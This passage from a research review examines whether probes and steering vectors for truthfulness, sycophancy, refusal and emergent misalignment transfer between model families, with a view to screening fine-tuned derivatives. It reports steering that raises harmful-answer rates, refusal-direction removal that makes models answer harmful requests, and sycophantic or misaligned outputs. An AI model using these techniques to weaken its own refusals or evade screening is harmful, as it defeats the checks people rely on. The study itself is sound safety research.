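| GPT-2 medium → GPT-2 small | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 | 9% |
| Gemma-2-2B → Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 39% |
| Gemma-2-9B → Gemma-2-2B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 | 8% |

Gemma-2-9B on its own typically gives the correct token a probability of 9.4%. When it continues from the 2B model's activations, that falls to 3.8%. Some drop is unavoidable, because the 2B model never computed everything the 9B model normally uses. But the combination did worse than the 2B model alone, so the smaller model's limits cannot explain the whole drop. In the GPT-2 pair, the smaller model's limits can explain nearly all of it, since the combined loss of 3.08 is almost the same as the small model's 3.07.

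Predicting text depends on thousands of directions at once, so a map that damages prediction may still preserve a single direction. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70m for eight yes-or-no classification tasks and applied them to activations converted from Pythia-160m. On average, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on Pythia-160m.

They also ran a harder version that limited each probe to between 1 and 50 features from a sparse autoencoder. The translated probes still beat probes on random features for most tasks, but they did poorly on programming code and language identification. Retraining the probes on the same translated features restored nearly all of the accuracy. The features had therefore kept the necessary information, but the old probes no longer combined them correctly.

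### Steering into another language

For steering, Chen and colleagues used vectors that make a model answer in a particular language. They computed one for each of 20 European languages in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, by subtracting the average activation on English text from the average on the other language. They then steered each model on 163 English prompts, none of which asked for another language, and counted the replies in the target language. Here are some of the results:

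| Language | 2B model, own vector | 2B model, vector from 9B | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 20 | 54% | 29% | 32% | 22% |

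The averages are misleading, because translation tended either to work well or to fail. The translated vectors worked more than 50% of the time in both directions for the same six languages: German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. In six other languages, including Czech, the 9B model's own vector worked at least 17% of the time, while the translated vector worked 1% of the time or less.

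In the 9B model, the translated vectors for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese worked far better than the model's own. Translation is unlikely to have improved them so much. More plausibly, something was wrong with the native vectors, perhaps the strength at which the researchers applied them. A native vector is therefore not always a good baseline, and matching a poor one is only weak evidence that a translated vector works well.

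Languages that were more common in the web text used to fit the map tended to transfer better. One would expect this if maps lose directions that rarely vary in the fitting text, and it suggests that misalignment directions may transfer poorly.

An experiment on GPT-2 suggests that this pattern isn't limited to languages. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, for example by turning a list of fruit into a list of animals. They called a feature structural if it responded to every version of a sentence and semantic otherwise. They then compared each feature's influence on the next token in the small model with that of its translated version in the larger one. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, whereas semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. A feature for malice would presumably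 be semantic, so an average over many features is a poor guide to whether it would transfer.

### Multiple-choice steering from Gemma 2B to 9B

Bello and colleagues also transferred steering vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. A vector for dogs made the larger model continue an unrelated sentence with a story about a dog-catcher, and a vector that affects refusals had much the same effect as the larger model's own refusal vector.

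Their main test used multiple-choice questions with two possible answers, such as whether the model would agree that secrecy helps it achieve its goals. They measured how strongly the model preferred one answer:

preference = score of answer 1 − score of answer 2

Steering the 9B model with its own vector and steering it with the translated one produced highly correlated preferences on most tasks.

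A high correlation between a model's preferences under a translated vector and under its own vector is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because even an ineffective translated vector can produce one. Suppose the unsteered model has preferences of 4, 0 and −3 on three questions, and its own vector raises each by 2, to 6, 2 and −1. A translated vector that does nothing leaves them at 4, 0 and −3. The correlation between the two sets of steered preferences is exactly 1, because adding 2 to every preference leaves the differences between them unchanged.

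The researchers also report low squared errors, whereas a translated vector that did nothing would produce a high error if the native vector's effect was large enough. But they compared the translated vector only with the native one, and not with a random vector of the same length, which would have shown how much of the agreement comes from the questions themselves. Their formula also adds the map's constant to each translated vector, although the constant should cancel when a map converts a change in activation. Every translated vector at a given layer may therefore share a component unrelated to the task.

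However, Bello and colleagues note that Oozeer and colleagues (2025) reported mixed or negative results with affine maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear map.

### Truthfulness and sentiment across three families

Sadeghi and Becker ran the most careful test between families, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They moved both probes and steering vectors for the same concepts between these models, whereas Chen and colleagues had tested probes on Pythia and GPT-2 and steering on Gemma. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, half of them positive.

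Probes were judged by AUROC, the chance that a random true answer scores higher than a random false one (or a positive review higher than a negative one). An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the target model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the translated probe has 0.90, the translated probe keeps 0.40/0.46, or 87%, of the above-chance performance.

They measured truthfulness steering by how much the vector raised the probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one, and sentiment steering by the shift from negative to positive words after "Overall, the experience was". Increasing a vector's strength increases its effect but also disturbs unrelated behaviour, so they compared vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same small amount.

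This is how much of the target model's own performance the translated directions kept:

| From → to | Truthfulness probe | Truthfulness steering | Sentiment probe | Sentiment steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
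| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept 81–91%, while steering vectors kept 44–93%. Steering did worse than probing in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was the transfer of sentiment from Llama to Qwen.

These 12 results are not independent, because they involve only three models, and anything unusual about Gemma affects eight of them. Sadeghi and Becker also used one layer per model for these transfers and left out the chat templates, so the figures may not hold for models in conversation.

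### How large is the gap?

Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker chose to class a direction as strongly shared if it kept at least 80% of the target's performance, and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. By this rule, only truthfulness from Llama to Gemma had a strongly shared probe and a weakly shared steering vector. Two sentiment transfers, from Llama to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen, were strongly shared for both probing and steering. The other nine transfers were inconclusive because steering fell between the two thresholds. Sadeghi and Becker call the difference between probing and steering a tendency, which seems fair.

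Part of the gap is due to a ceiling on AUROC. The native probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, and so close to 1, a probe can become considerably worse without losing much AUROC. A measure without this ceiling is d′, the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed,

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than x standard deviations above its average. An AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to a d′ of 2.66. If translation removes a third of that, leaving 1.77, the AUROC is still 0.895, which is 84% of the above-chance performance.

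Measured by d′, the translated probes kept 65–79% and did better than steering in 9 of the 12 comparisons. They still did better in all six truthfulness comparisons, but the difference for sentiment was no longer clear.

A third concept provides some further support. The researchers asked each model 4,000 factual questions from a dataset called PopQA, six times each, and labelled a question "unknown" if the model never answered it correctly. Native probes were a little further below the ceiling here, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.94. Translated probes kept 89–96% of the native probes' above-chance AUROC, or 82–92% of their d′. The steering vectors were meant to make a model say that it didn't know. On questions where the model's wrong answers varied between attempts, translated vectors increased these admissions by only 30–79% as much as native ones did. Translated probes kept more of the native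 effect than translated vectors in all six transfers, whether measured by AUROC or d′.

The maps may also cause some of the steering loss, because they fitted texts about truthfulness and sentiment much less well than neutral text. The fit was worse for truthfulness than for sentiment, and truthfulness vectors kept less of their effect (58% on average, compared with 75%). Better maps might therefore preserve more of the effect, but two concepts are too few to establish this. A better test would be to fit the maps on text closer to each concept and repeat the comparison.

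### Plain differences in means transfer less well

The probes that kept 81–91% were not plain differences in means, the usual kind of misalignment direction. Sadeghi and Becker adjusted each difference in means for how much the activations vary within each group:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(mean₁ − mean₀)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how the activations vary, individually and together, among texts of the same class, and λ limits the size of the adjustment. The adjustment gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class differ widely.

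Suppose that activations have two dimensions, and the averages for true and false answers differ by 2 in each. Within each group, the activations are normally distributed and the dimensions are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The difference in means, (2, 2), weights both dimensions equally, so most of the variation in the score comes from the noisy first dimension, and the AUROC is only 0.61. With λ = 0, the adjustment divides each entry by that dimension's variance, giving (2/100, 2/1) = (0.02, 2). This probe nearly ignores the first dimension, and its AUROC is 0.92.

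The real models showed a similar difference. The adjusted probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 in their own models, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the plain differences in means. Gemma's differences in means were the worst, and when translated into Llama and Qwen as probes, they reached only 0.52–0.58, little better than guessing. This was mostly because they were already poor in Gemma, not because of the translation.

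A misalignment direction that separates two groups poorly in its source model is therefore unlikely to separate them better in another model, so it may be worth adjusting before translation. The adjustment requires no new labels, because Σ can be computed from the same activations as the averages. However, the adjusted truthfulness probes were weak steering vectors, with 21–64% of the effect of the plain difference in means in the same model. Screening and steering a model may require separate directions.

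In these tests, the probes distinguished true from false texts within an unmodified model. Screening requires distinguishing an altered model from its base on the same text, and a probe that separates true from false texts well could still miss the shift caused by fine-tuning.

### Must a translated direction resemble the native one?

A translated steering vector can work even if it points in a very different direction from the target model's own. Sadeghi and Becker found that Llama's and Qwen's sentiment vectors, after translation, had cosines of about zero with Gemma's own vector (−0.17 and −0.02) but produced 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Most of Gemma's difference-in-means vector seems to lie along directions that have little to do with sentiment, so a translated vector can lack that part and still work.

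In the other ten transfers, the translated vector's cosine with the native vector was 0.53–0.81. To judge whether this was high, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the labels in the source model, so that "true" and "false" no longer meant anything, then computed a new difference in means and translated it. The 95th percentile of the resulting cosines ranged from 0.12 to 0.66, depending on the pair of models and the concept. The real vector's cosine was above that percentile in all ten transfers.

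Shuffled labels are a much stricter specificity control than random directions, which would be almost perpendicular to the native vector. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and any difference between two groups of texts is likely to partly align with those directions. So a cosine of 0.5 with the native vector could be strong evidence in one pair of models and no evidence in another.

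### Predicting wrong answers in 42 pairs of models

Sudakov and colleagues used their MATCHA maps to test more model pairings than anyone else, 42 in all, among seven Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Thirty of the pairings are between families and 12 are between sizes of Llama or Qwen, so this is also the broadest follow-up to the 2025 work on sizes.

The probe had to detect hallucinations, meaning wrong answers, to questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Its AUROC was 0.66–0.69 on average, depending on which model had more layers:

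| Translation method | Same number of layers | Probe from a shallower model | Probe from a deeper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Same relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Separate linear map for each layer | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |

The paper describes these groups by model size but sorts them by number of layers, so Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36, counts as bigger than Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28.

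MATCHA was better than the alternatives in every group, but an AUROC of 0.69 would be poor for a screening tool, because a random wrong answer would score lower than a random correct one 31% of the time. The comparison only includes translation methods, so without the AUROC of a native probe, we can't tell how much performance the translation lost. The AUROC may be low just because wrong answers are hard to detect in these models.

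This result is much lower than for the "unknown" probes, but the tasks are different. Llama, Qwen and Gemma declined to answer most of the PopQA questions, so the "unknown" probes mainly had to separate questions a model would decline from questions it would get right. When Sadeghi and Becker excluded the declined questions and looked only at wrong answers, even native probes predicted whether the model could also produce the correct answer with an AUROC of only 0.61–0.64.

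A translated hallucination probe might also detect generally difficult questions instead of gaps in the new model's knowledge. The questions that the three models in the PopQA experiment couldn't answer overlapped moderately, so a probe for difficulty would work to some extent in all of them. A misalignment probe has the same weakness if it responds to provocative questions, since many models give bad answers to these.

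MATCHA's maps did well at matching prompts between models. Sudakov and colleagues used them to convert one model's activations for 300 test prompts, then found the closest real activation in the other model to each converted one. The two came from the same prompt 81–85% of the time. A map can therefore preserve enough information to identify a prompt even when a probe applied to its output has only modest success.

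Maps to and from Gemma were consistently worse on these retrieval measures. The paper does not show that Gemma's probes were also worse, and Sadeghi and Becker found no such weakness in the newer Gemma 3. In a separate experiment, translated vectors also changed how often models refused requests, and MATCHA again did better than the other methods.

### Persona vectors from Llama to Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the concepts closest to misalignment. They used Anthropic's method to compute "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating" vectors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then translated them to Qwen3-8B through the shared features of their crosscoder. With the translated sycophancy vector, Qwen flattered users much as Llama did with the original.

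The three vectors' highest cosines with any single feature were only 0.26 to 0.38, so none was just a copy of a feature the crosscoder had already learned. The result therefore suggests that the shared features can be combined to represent a new direction. However, the main evidence is a side-by-side comparison of sycophantic replies, with no success rate and no comparison to a native Qwen vector or a random vector of the same length.

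The same paper gives a good reason to compare translated vectors with a random one. When Jiralerspong and Bricken scored individual features for exclusivity, a feature for three-dimensional vectors made both models talk about mathematics, which is fairly convincing evidence of transfer. But at a moderate strength, the translated features for floating islands and legal language both made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". The two concepts are unrelated, so Qwen probably repeats this phrase when something disturbs its activations. Researchers who look only at the output of one translated vector could mistake such a general disturbance for the vector's own effect.

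Sycophantic replies are harder to explain this way, because they are coherent and match the intended trait. But chat models are often somewhat sycophantic even without steering. Counting sycophantic replies with the translated vector, a shuffled-label vector and no vector would show how much of the effect was specific to the translated vector.

### Why probes may transfer better than steering vectors

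The five studies used different measures, so their results are not directly comparable:

| Study | Models | What moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Pythia-70m to 160m | probes for eight tasks | about as accurate as native probes |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | language steering vectors | 22–29% of replies in the right language, against 32–54% for native vectors |
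| Bello and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B to 9B | multiple-choice steering vectors | high correlation with native steering on most tasks |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Llama, Qwen and Gemma | truthfulness and sentiment probes | 81–91% of native above-chance AUROC |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Llama, Qwen and Gemma | truthfulness and sentiment steering vectors | 44–93% of the native effect |
| Sudakov and colleagues | 42 pairings of seven models | hallucination probes | AUROC of 0.66–0.69 |
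| Jiralerspong and Bricken | Llama to Qwen | sycophancy steering vector | similar replies in both models |

Only Sadeghi and Becker compared probing and steering under comparable conditions, so the evidence that probes transfer better than steering vectors comes mainly from their three models. They interpret their results to mean that models differ less in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed.

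A simpler, geometric explanation is that the same error in a direction can harm steering more than probing. Suppose the target's native direction is (1, 0) and the translated direction is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine of 0.6. If only movement along the first axis changes the model's behaviour, the translated vector has 60% of the native effect at the same strength. It also moves activations along the second axis, which does nothing useful and may disturb something else.

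Now use the same two directions as probes. Suppose that true and false answers differ by 3 along the first axis, with a standard deviation of 1, and don't differ along the second, where the standard deviation is 0.5. The native probe has a d′ of 3. For the translated probe, the gap between the groups is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the standard deviation is

√(0.6² × 1² + 0.8² × 0.5²) = 0.72

so its d′ is 1.8/0.72 = 2.5. It keeps 83% of the native d′ and 95% of the above-chance AUROC, compared with 60% of the steering effect. The probe loses little because activations hardly vary along the wrong part of its direction. If they varied a lot there, with a standard deviation of 5 instead of 0.5, d′ would fall to 0.45 and the probe would do much worse than the steering vector.

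This is less likely for probes because of how researchers fit the maps. The probe law in effect predicts the old probe's scores, so a component that added a lot of noise to them on the fitting text would increase the error, and the regression tends to remove it. The regression can also use any feature in the target that accompanies the concept, whether or not that feature affects what the model writes. A steering vector has to change something that the later layers act on, and the fitting procedure doesn't test for that.

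## What happened when a misalignment direction was moved between families?

Researchers have found misalignment directions within several model families, but moving one between families has worked much less well. Syed appears to be the only researcher who has tried this with emergent misalignment. In most pairs of models, the translated direction could distinguish a fine-tuned model's activations from the original's. Subtracting it reduced the unwanted behaviour in half the pairs, but random vectors of the same length often had a similar effect. Syed concludes that a direction from one family can screen models from another but cannot correct them. The evidence for both claims is weak, because Syed reports no test of a translated direction on a harmless derivative and tried only one, rather fragile, method of translation.

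### Native directions in several families

The widest comparison comes from Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models on insecure code, ran the same coding requests through each fine-tuned model and its original, and averaged the difference in activations over all the prompt tokens. They then added this vector to the original model and gave it harmful requests. These are the shares of requests in one test set, StrongREJECT, that received a coherent and harmful answer:

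| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with the vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

The vector made every model more harmful, even Gemma and Llama, which the fine-tuning had not made more harmful. One possible reason is that the researchers added the vector at three times its natural size in their main experiments. The requests were also openly harmful, so the test partly measures whether a model still refuses. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which random vectors also weakened refusals, so a comparison with random vectors would make the result more convincing.

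A family can have a useful direction even where the plain difference in means fails. That method failed when Li and colleagues added random tokens to questions for Gemma-3-27B. They then used ridge regression to find the direction in the original model's activations that best predicted how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers would be. This direction's correlation with the changes in harmfulness was 0.55 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.75 in Qwen3.5-27B.

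*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also provides some evidence from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering with an honesty vector from the original model lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. The vector was therefore still useful after harmful training, as expected if fine-tuning preserves a model's coordinates.

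### Syed's experiment

Syed used small instruction-tuned models from four families: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B and, from the French company Mistral, Ministral-3-3B. Each model received the same LoRA training on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The experiment then had four steps:

1. Run 115 prompts through each fine-tuned model and its original, and compute the difference in means at the last token of the final layer.
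2. For each of the twelve ordered pairs of models, fit a ridge map on activations from the same prompts and translate the source's direction into the target.
3. Check whether the translated direction separates the target's fine-tuned activations from its original ones.
4. Subtract the translated direction while the fine-tuned target answers the prompts, at three strengths, and report the strength that works best.

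The measure of bad behaviour was "code spillover", the number of responses that contained code, code-like syntax or references to insecure programming. A text-matching rule counted these responses, and its labels matched a human's on all 60 responses checked.

Native directions worked well on this measure:

| Model | Spillover before fine-tuning | Spillover after | Steering run, no steering | Steering run, own direction subtracted |
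|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 | 76 | 70 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 43 | 49 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 72 | 83 | 32 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 4 | 50 | 55 | 17 |

The 99.6% separation in all four models amounts to one error among 230 activations. Subtracting a model's own direction removed between 21 and 51 bad responses out of 115. To test whether the effect was specific to that direction, Syed also tried three kinds of control of the same length: a random vector, a vector perpendicular to the real one, and a direction from the wrong layer. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, no control came close to matching the real direction's effect. In Gemma, one of four random vectors had too large an effect, so the result there is less certain.

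Adding the direction to the original models had little effect. Spillover rose from 4 to 14 in Qwen and stayed at 4 in the other three. Cao and colleagues did induce misbehaviour with their vectors, possibly because they changed the activations at every prompt token and at the start of the answer, and got their strongest effects in middle-to-late layers.

The fine-tuned Llama model gave 72 bad responses in the first run and 83 in the steering run, although Syed had changed nothing in between. So a difference of about ten between two runs is weak evidence of an effect.

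### Twelve translations

The translated directions gave these results. The intervals come from resampling the data, and the last column lists the controls whose reduction was at least half the real direction's.

| Source → target | Separation | 95% interval | Spillover before | Spillover after | Controls that did too well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma → Qwen | 77% | 64–85% | 70 | 27 | random, wrong source or layer |
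| Gemma → Llama | 87% | 75–93% | 79 | 56 | all three |
| Gemma → Ministral | 90% | 84–93% | 55 | 35 | all three |
| Qwen → Llama | 77% | 67–83% | 79 | 33 | all three |
| Qwen → Ministral | 72% | 65–80% | 55 | 30 | random, perpendicular |
| Qwen → Gemma | 23% | 4–97% | 49 | 49 | n/a |
| Ministral → Llama | 92% | 74–93% | 82 | 69 | all three |
| Ministral → Qwen | 85% | 67–87% | 72 | 71 | n/a |
| Ministral → Gemma | 90% | 20–97% | 50 | 50 | n/a |
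| Llama → Qwen | 75% | 68–81% | 70 | 70 | n/a |
| Llama → Gemma | 93% | 8–97% | 49 | 49 | n/a |
| Llama → Ministral | 80% | 69–84% | 55 | 55 | n/a |

Six of the twelve directions reduced spillover, by 13 to 46 responses. The smallest reduction came from moving Ministral's direction to Llama. It was the best of three attempts at different strengths, and it is hardly larger than the difference between Llama's two unsteered runs.

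How well a direction separated activations did not predict how well it steered. The six directions that steered averaged 82.5% separation, while those that failed to steer, excluding Qwen to Gemma, averaged 84.6%.

A direction with no information would score about 50%. Qwen to Gemma scored 23%, so the translated direction probably points the wrong way and would score 77% if reversed. Syed attributes the failure to a mismatch between the two activation spaces that became visible only with more prompts. However, the interval of 4–97% suggests that the sign depends on which examples are sampled. The other two directions translated into Gemma have the same problem. A screen using a direction with the wrong sign would give a misaligned derivative a low score and let it pass.

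The map may cause these reversals. Syed's formula for it has no constant term, so unless Syed subtracted the averages first, the map must send the source's average activation to the target's. If those averages are long, even a small component along one of them can dominate the translated vector. For example, suppose the source's average activation lies along its first axis, and the map sends (1, 0) to (0, 10) and (0, 1) to (0.5, 0). Two similar source directions then become

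(0.1, 1) → (0.5, 1)
(−0.1, 1) → (0.5, −1)

The source directions have a cosine of 0.98, but their translations have a cosine of −0.6.

The nine directions translated into Qwen, Llama and Ministral are more encouraging. All nine separated the activations better than chance, and none of their intervals includes 50%. That would be unlikely if the signs were random, although the nine pairs involve only four models. These directions probably contain some information about how fine-tuning changed the target. But Syed computed the directions, fitted the maps and tested the results on the same few prompts, so accuracy on new prompts could be lower.

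### Why did random vectors work?

In the fine-tuned Llama model, a random control vector had little effect when it was as long as Llama's own direction, but when it was as long as the direction translated from Qwen, it removed at least half as many bad responses as the translated direction did. The model and layer were the same in both tests, so either the second random vector was longer or Syed produced it differently.

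Syed's figures suggest that length is at least part of the answer. The paper describes its effect sizes as Cohen's d, which, like d′, measures a gap in standard deviations, but this cannot be right for the translated directions. The effect size for Gemma to Llama is 222.9, and two groups that far apart would not overlap, yet the separation was only 87%.

The numbers look more like plain differences between average dot products. If so, Llama's own direction v has v · v = 18.6, and the direction t translated from Gemma has v · t = 222.9. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so

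‖t‖ / ‖v‖ ≥ 222.9 / 18.6 = 12

If Syed calculated both figures in the same way, the translated vector would be at least twelve times as long as the native one. Even at a strength of a quarter, the lowest Syed tried, it would push the activation at least three times as far as the native direction does at full strength. Comparing the lengths of the two vectors would be an easy way to check whether the figures were calculated in the same way.

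A random vector was also more likely to succeed because of where Syed steered. According to the paper, steering changed only the final layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. No later layer uses that activation, so the change directly affects only the first token of the answer. An answer that starts with an ordinary word rather than code may well continue without code. In the study by Sinii and colleagues, a last-layer vector worked in much the same way by making answers begin with "To". Any vector large enough to change the first token could reduce spillover this way.

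Alternatively, the map itself may have put some of the target's misalignment direction into the controls. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, point out that a flexible map can recreate the target's own direction from an unrelated input. In their refusal experiments, they sent random vectors through the same map as the real direction, then removed any component along the target's refusal direction. If Syed's random vectors went through the map without this last step, they may not have been truly random in the target.

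With that precaution, Bosco and Srinivasan found an effect specific to the translated direction, which Syed did not. They translated refusal directions between pairs of models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention heads. Removing the translated direction made the target model answer harmful requests about as often as removing its own direction did, while random vectors had far less effect. Refusal may be easier to translate than misalignment, and they fitted their maps on harmful and harmless prompts, which would help. Still, the result suggests that Syed's failure may come from the translation method rather than from a general limit on steering across families.

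Syed's specificity test could also miss a real effect. A direction fails if a control achieves at least half as much reduction, so one that worked 1.9 times as well as a random direction would fail.

### Donors and receivers

Syed describes Gemma and Qwen as "donors", whose directions work in other models, and Llama as a "receiver", in which other models' directions work. Gemma's direction reduced spillover in all three other models, Qwen's in two, Ministral's in one and Llama's in none. No other model's direction worked in Gemma. Syed notes that Gemma was the best donor even though it had the least spillover of its own, and recommends basing a screen on a reference model from a strong donor family.

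A simpler explanation may be that steering worked whenever the translated vector was long enough to disrupt the target. The effect sizes of the native directions were 614.4 in Gemma, 95.5 in Qwen, 24.0 in Ministral and 18.6 in Llama. All six successful transfers went from a model with a larger effect size to one with a smaller effect size, and all six failures went the other way. Only one of the 924 ways to choose six of the twelve pairs fits this order exactly. We would expect this pattern if the explanation were right, though patterns are easy to find after the fact. Syed's fixed ridge penalty would contribute to the pattern, since it shrinks directions from models with small activations the most.

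An unusually good match with the other models also seems unlikely to explain Gemma's success, since Sudakov and colleagues got their worst maps with the same Gemma model.

The donor pattern is about steering, whereas screening only requires reading activations. Averaged over the other three models, separation was 84.7% for Gemma's direction, 82.7% for Llama's and 89% for Ministral's. Llama's average includes the very uncertain result with Gemma as the target, but there is little evidence here that Gemma is a better reference model for screening.

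### Stray code is not the same as misalignment

Code spillover measures how much the format of the training data carries over into other answers, which may have little to do with harmful intent. It counts a model as misaligned for answering a question about trust with a harmless Python function, but not for recommending fraud without using code. Fifteen of the 115 prompts were also about coding, so some code is expected in the answers.

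In the fine-tuned Qwen model, the spillover depended partly on the subject of the prompt. It occurred on 80% of the 70 prompts about power, deception, manipulation and similar subjects, and on 44% of the 45 prompts about coding, harmless facts and neutral reasoning. In Gemma, the two rates were nearly the same, at 39% and 36%.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as emergent only if both the prompt and the misaligned content lie outside the domain of the fine-tuning data. Spillover would not count under this definition, because insecure code from a model trained on insecure code falls within that domain, whatever the question was.

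Cao and colleagues found that one model can give more harmful answers than another while scoring lower for unrequested code. The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B gave harmful answers to 11.5% of the StrongREJECT requests and scored 81 out of 100 for unrequested code. When they steered the original model, it gave harmful answers to 18.2% of the requests but scored only 7 for code. A direction for unrequested code could therefore fail to detect a model that gives harmful answers in plain English.

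It isn't clear that Syed's models were misaligned in the usual sense. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two became more misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Nadaf likewise found little effect in Qwen2.5-14B. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for models trained on the same code presented as teaching material. Syed's models are much smaller, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In small models, bad medical advice causes emergent misalignment much more reliably than insecure code does, so it would have made a better test.

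### Is screening feasible?

Syed uses the separation figures to argue for screening, but the tests that produced them were easier than screening. In each test, half of the activations came from the fine-tuned model and half from the original, and the threshold was the median of all of them. A screener has to compare an unknown upload with its base and decide whether the difference is dangerous.

The difference should not be hard to detect. If the scores are normally distributed, a separation of 77% corresponds to a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations between the two averages. Over 115 prompts, that gap would be more than ten times its standard error. But a derivative model trained on cookery might produce an equally clear gap, and the false positive rate depends on how often this happens.

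Syed's only harmless derivative was the Qwen model trained on secure code. Its effect size of zero is strange, because Syed computed the direction from that same model, and the difference between two averages normally has a positive dot product with itself. The effect can be zero only if training left the average activation unchanged or nearly so. A LoRA adapter has no effect before training begins, so one explanation is that the adapter failed to load or train.

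Other harmless fine-tunes also leave clear traces in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* covers 33 fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, most trained on false facts or a word-guessing game. The traces usually revealed the subject of the training, but mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of this signal. A harmful derivative trained on such a mixture might therefore be harder to detect than Syed's models, which were trained only on insecure code.

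Syed reports no test of a translated direction on the secure-code model, so that model also provides little evidence about them. The paper compares against random vectors for steering, but not for how well the translated directions separate the two groups. A random direction may pick up part of any large shift in activations, so it could separate the groups quite well, though its sign would be right half the time.

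Better material for such a test now exists. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers. A direction translated from one family should give the harmful models in another family higher scores than their controls. If the harmful models and controls score alike, the direction is detecting the subject or format of the training data.

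### Larger models and other kinds of harm

No one seems to have repeated Syed's experiment with larger models, other harmful datasets or a better map between the models. Li and colleagues found that the directions for insecure code and bad medical advice are almost perpendicular in OLMo-3.1-32B, so even a perfect translation of the insecure-code direction would probably miss bad medical advice in the new family.

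The closest related evidence concerns sycophancy, which, like misalignment, is a property of how a model behaves and not just of the text it reads. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. Their sycophancy probe had to predict whether the target model would change its answer to agree with the user. A difference-in-means probe had an AUROC of 0.78 in its own model and 0.71 after translation to another, while a logistic regression probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62. AUROC fell much less for probes that detected properties of the prompt.

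Part of the loss arose because the models often gave in to the user on different prompts, not because of translation. Even a probe that perfectly recovered the source model's behaviour would therefore make mistakes about the target's. On prompts where the user's opinion contradicted the answer both models would otherwise have given, this disagreement explained almost all of the loss for the difference in means. A misalignment direction computed by comparing answers within one model could have the same weakness. Syed's kind of direction, which compares a fine-tuned model with its original, partly avoids this weakness because all the prompts from one model have the same label.

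Alpman and Altun's results also suggest how to improve on Syed's method. Their orthogonal maps, fitted on 600 neutral sentences, transferred probes better than ridge maps did, even though the ridge maps predicted activations more accurately. The ridge maps shrank some directions much more than others, which distorted the probes. Like Syed, they had less success changing a model's behaviour than reading its activations. Their preliminary attempts to write translated activations or weights into the target failed the criteria they had set in advance, so they limited the study to probes.

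## Can a detector calibrated on some models be used on another?

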